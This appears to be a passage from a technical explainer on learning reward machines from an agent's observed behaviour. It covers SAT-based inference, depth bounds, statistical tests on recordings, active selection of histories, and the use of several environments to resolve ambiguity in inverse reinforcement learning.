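If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two sequences, those sequences must have led to different nodes. For example, suppose a white cell has a brown tile on its left and a yellow tile on its right. After "blue, white" the robot nearly always goes left, and after "blue, brown, white" it nearly always goes right. The robot is in the same position both times, so its choice must depend on something it remembers, and the machine needs two nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example, but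 "separated pair" is a clearer name because neither sequence has to violate the task.

A SAT solver then looks for the smallest machine in which the two sequences of every separated pair end at different nodes, much as it does for automata. Here the variables describe only the transitions, and each pair adds a constraint. Four nodes and four labels need only 64 variables, so the number of pairs largely determines the size of the problem.

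If we know that repeating a label never changes the node, we can add this as a constraint and drop pairs that differ only in repetitions. The gridworld meets this condition because two water tiles in a row have the same effect as one. Once the learner has the nodes and transitions, an inverse reinforcement learning method finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

### What even a complete policy leaves open

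Identical behaviour doesn't prove that two sequences led to the same node. In the gridworld's automaton, nothing the robot does after "done" or "failed" makes any difference, so an agent with no other goals moves at random in both. The learner therefore has no separated pair to distinguish them and merges them into a single node, "over". The resulting three nodes (dry, wet and over) produce the same policy as the original four, provided that the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching yellow when dry and 0 for every other transition. If the robot had to keep avoiding lava after recharging, as in the 2018 wording, that behaviour would distinguish "done" from "failed".

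Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal agents have the same prefix tree policy. A learner given only the policy can at best find a machine in the right equivalence class.

The rewards themselves can vary even when the nodes and transitions don't. Suppose the discount is 0.9, and add three payments to the three-node machine:

- a fine of 0.9 when the robot gets wet;
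- 0.1 for each further step on which it stays wet;
- 1 when it stops being wet, whether by drying off, recharging or touching lava.

If the robot dries off on the next step, the reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after discounting, which cancels the penalty. If it takes one step longer, it receives 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.9, the same total. The later rewards always cancel the penalty, so the robot behaves exactly as before. But the machine now gives the same reward for recharging while wet as for recharging while dry. Someone who read the rewards as a list of what the task allows would conclude that it allows recharging while wet. The robot still dries off first, because only then can it earn the reward for a dry recharge.

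### How long the histories have to be

The learner can't compare infinitely many label sequences. Shehab and colleagues prove that it never needs any longer than

|S| · u_max²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes.

The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side on the same path. Each step has a current cell, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate, so there are at most |S| · u_max · u_max combinations. A path with more steps than this must repeat a combination. Cutting the part between the two occurrences leaves a shorter path that ends in the same cell and at the same two nodes. So if a candidate wrongly sends a long separated pair to one node, it does the same with a shorter pair that the learner has already seen.

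For two environment states and two nodes, the bound is 2 × 2² = 8. For the gridworld with 64 cells and up to four nodes, it is 64 × 4² = 1,024, and there are up to 5^1,024 label sequences of that length. The theorem therefore guarantees that finite information is enough, but the learner could never collect that much.

The examples needed far less. In this table, the bounds follow from the formula:

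| Task | States | Bound | Depth used | Separated pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol, with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |
| Stack blocks, avoiding a bad arrangement | 60 | 540 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s |

In the first task, the solver found six machines, all renamings of the true one. A learner can tell from such a result that it has seen enough. The true machine always satisfies the constraints, so if all the solutions are renamings of one machine, that machine must be the right one. Without the rule about repeated labels, the solver found 168,341 pairs for the same task and took 6.97 seconds. Writing out all the extra constraints took much longer.

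The map also affects the necessary depth. With the hallway, the shortest sequence that reaches the last node has five labels instead of three, because the robot passes through the hallway between rooms.

The last task shows the same ambiguity as "done" and "failed". The true machine has four nodes. One gives a reward of 1 forever after success, and another gives no reward forever after the bad arrangement. The agent's actions don't affect its reward in either node, so it acts at random in both, and the learner returned a machine with three nodes. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions. They infer that recovering the four-node machine would require longer histories. But by their definition of a separated pair, no history can separate two nodes in which the agent always behaves the same. Longer histories could therefore reduce the number of solutions,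 but they could never leave only the true machine.

### From a known policy to a pile of recordings

An observer normally has recordings instead of a policy, and must estimate each action's probability from how often the agent took it. Small samples make almost any two histories look different. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair as separated only if the difference is statistically convincing. With |A| actions and n visits to a cell after a given history, the chance that the estimated probabilities are off by more than ε in total is at most

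(2^|A| − 2) · e^(−nε²/2).

They set ε to half the distance between the two estimates and accept the pair if the two error probabilities add up to at most a chosen limit α.

Suppose a robot goes left 90 per cent of the time after one history and 5 per cent after another, and otherwise goes right. The total difference is 1.7, so ε is 0.85. With four actions and α = 0.05, the learner needs to observe what the robot does after each history 18 times. If the shares were 60 and 50 per cent, it would need 1,266 observations for each. Collecting them takes more episodes when a history includes a rare event. If each episode contains one move on which the wind could blow the robot into the water, it takes 576 episodes on average to see 18 falls.

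When the learner tests thousands of pairs, some false ones will pass. A MaxSAT solver handles these by satisfying as many pairs as it can rather than all of them. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), applies the method to a robotic arm with continuous states and to recordings of real mice.

### When the labels are unknown too

So far the learner has known which cells are water and which are lava. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption. The learner sees only which cells the agent visits and how it acts after each path, and must infer both the labels and the reward machine.

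A 4x4 grid with four labels has 4¹⁵, or about a billion, possible labellings once the first cell's label is fixed. Each can be paired with any of about four billion transition tables for a four-node machine, giving 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The 8x8 gridworld with five colours has about 10⁴⁴ labellings, before counting transition tables.

The SAT encoding gets extra variables for each cell's label, and the depth bound stays at |S| · u_max². But the number of histories grows much faster than before, because the learner can no longer treat two paths with the same colours as one history. On the patrol task, paths of up to nine steps produced 414 million separated pairs, taking up 24.76 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final cell, and it still needed about two hours on average. With known labels and a depth of six, the solver had finished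 the same task in under a second.

The learner found 36 solutions, all of them renamings of the true machine and its labels. It had therefore inferred from the agent's movements alone which cells belong to the same room.

Most of the 414 million pairs were redundant. To avoid collecting them, the active version starts from a short depth and chooses which longer paths to examine:

1. It draws a sample of the machines that still fit, such as 200.
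2. It looks for pairs of paths, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell. It prefers pairs that about half of the sampled machines send to one node and the other half send to two.
3. It finds out how the agent would act after the 250 most evenly split pairs.
4. If the agent acts differently after the two paths, it eliminates every machine that sent both to the same node.
5. It adds a step to the path length and repeats until only renamings of one machine remain.

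This resembles asking a teacher about a trace on which two candidates disagree, but the answer is useful only if the agent acts differently after the two paths. If it acts the same, the learner can't eliminate any candidates, because two different nodes may produce the same action.

For the patrol task, the active version started with all paths of up to six steps, which left 1,152 solutions. It compares with the exhaustive version as follows:

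| | All paths | Chosen paths |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Number of paths | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Separated pairs | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Memory use fell by a factor of about 170, but the running time only halved. Solving the initial six-step problem took about 2,350 of the 3,545 seconds, before the learner had chosen any path. With a sample of 200 machines, only the 36 renamings remained as solutions by 13 steps in 29 of 30 trials. When the learner chose pairs at random, an average of 378 solutions remained.

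The second task was to pick up and deliver goods in a cycle while avoiding a danger zone. At three steps, more than 150,000 solutions fitted, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 machines, all 15 trials reached the true machine by 12 steps, while random choice had made no useful progress after 20.

Unknown labels would cause an extra problem in the gridworld, because every contact with a yellow or red tile, including recharging while dry and touching lava, leads to the node "over". The separated pairs therefore don't prevent the solver from giving yellow and red tiles the same label. The robot approaches yellow tiles and avoids red ones, which would show the difference, but the method uses that information only later, when it fits the rewards.

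### When the agent is merely competent

Both results assume an agent that maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. This is the same kind of agent as in the causal entropy model, but with an infinite horizon. The randomness helps the learner because the agent has some chance of making any possible move, so every possible history appears given enough recordings. A perfect planner would rarely make a mistake, so the learner would have little chance to see how it recovers from one.

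The learner can find the nodes and transitions even if the agent isn't optimal. As Shehab and colleagues point out, this part of the method uses neither optimality nor the environment's transition probabilities. It only requires the agent's action probabilities to be determined by the current cell and node. A robot that often slipped past the brown tile wouldn't affect this step if it did so with the same probability whenever it was wet. But the next stage fits rewards on the assumption that the policy is optimal, so the learner would treat the robot's clumsiness as a preference.

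Other imperfections can add nodes that have nothing to do with the task. If the robot becomes more cautious for a few moves after a gust, its behaviour depends on its recent history, and the learner will represent the caution as part of the task. A robot that gradually forgets it is wet has a similar effect, because its behaviour changes with the number of steps since it touched water. Shehab and colleagues distinguish memory that the task requires from memory that an agent needs because it can't observe everything. A robot that remembers where it last saw a recharge tile would be using the second kind, but the method could not distinguish it from the first.

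A deadline causes the same difficulty. In the 15-step episodes of the earlier experiments, a robot with two moves left may behave differently from one with ten left, even if both are dry and in the same cell. To avoid false pairs, the learner would have to compare only histories of equal length.

If the true machine has more nodes than the bound u_max, the sufficient depth calculated from that bound may be too short, and the learner can return a machine that fits every history so far but fails on longer ones. A larger bound is safer, but doubling u_max makes the sufficient depth four times as large.

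### Several maps instead of one

Watching the same agent in other environments can break ties that no amount of data from one environment would. Each of these maps separates the full gridworld task from one rival:

| Rival specification | Map | Robot with the full task | Robot with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava rule | Lava on the shortest route to a recharge tile | Goes around the lava | Goes through it |
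| No drying rule | Robot starts in water, with a recharge tile nearer than any brown tile | Dries off first | Recharges at once |
| Always visit brown before recharging | Robot starts dry beside a recharge tile, far from any brown tile | Recharges at once | Goes to the brown tile first |
| A wet recharge doesn't count, but the robot can dry off and try again | A recharge tile lies between the water and the nearest brown tile | Goes around the recharge tile | Goes over it |

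Sometimes changing the wind is enough to distinguish two specifications, without changing the layout. Suppose the robot's usual route passes three cells directly above lava. If the wind blows with probability 1/32, the chance of being pushed into the lava is about 9 per cent, and a fallible robot might take that route whether or not its specification requires it to avoid lava. If the wind blows with probability 1/4, the chance is 58 per cent. A robot that takes a longer route only in strong wind is very probably avoiding the lava.

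For ordinary rewards, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, in the setting it studies, a single expert in a single environment never identifies the reward. It gives conditions under which two or more experts with the same reward, acting in environments that differ enough, determine that reward up to an added constant. One expert is also enough if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts. Simulating robots with different friction or object masses is a practical way to get such variation.

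*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that comes from how a reward is written down, which it treats as superficial, from ambiguity that comes from the limited choice of experiments. New environments can remove only the second kind. The fine for getting wet and its later refund are an example of the first kind, because they cancel on every map.

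The same paper shows that if a learner can design its environments freely, the number it needs to identify a reward over d states to within an error of ε grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). At ε = 0.01, going from 64 states to 4,096 raises this logarithm by about half. For a learner with a restricted choice of environments and few demonstrations, the paper gives a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the environment expected to rule out the most rewards. The resulting selection is close to the best possible.

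A learner could choose maps for specifications in the same way, by predicting what the robot would do under each remaining candidate and picking the map on which the predictions differ most. It would have to plan for every candidate on every map. At two seconds per plan, comparing 20 candidates on 50 maps would take a little over half an hour, so this is practical only after the search has reduced the candidates to a short list. The list must also contain the right specification. If every candidate on it lacks the lava rule, the learner has no reason to choose a map with lava in the way.
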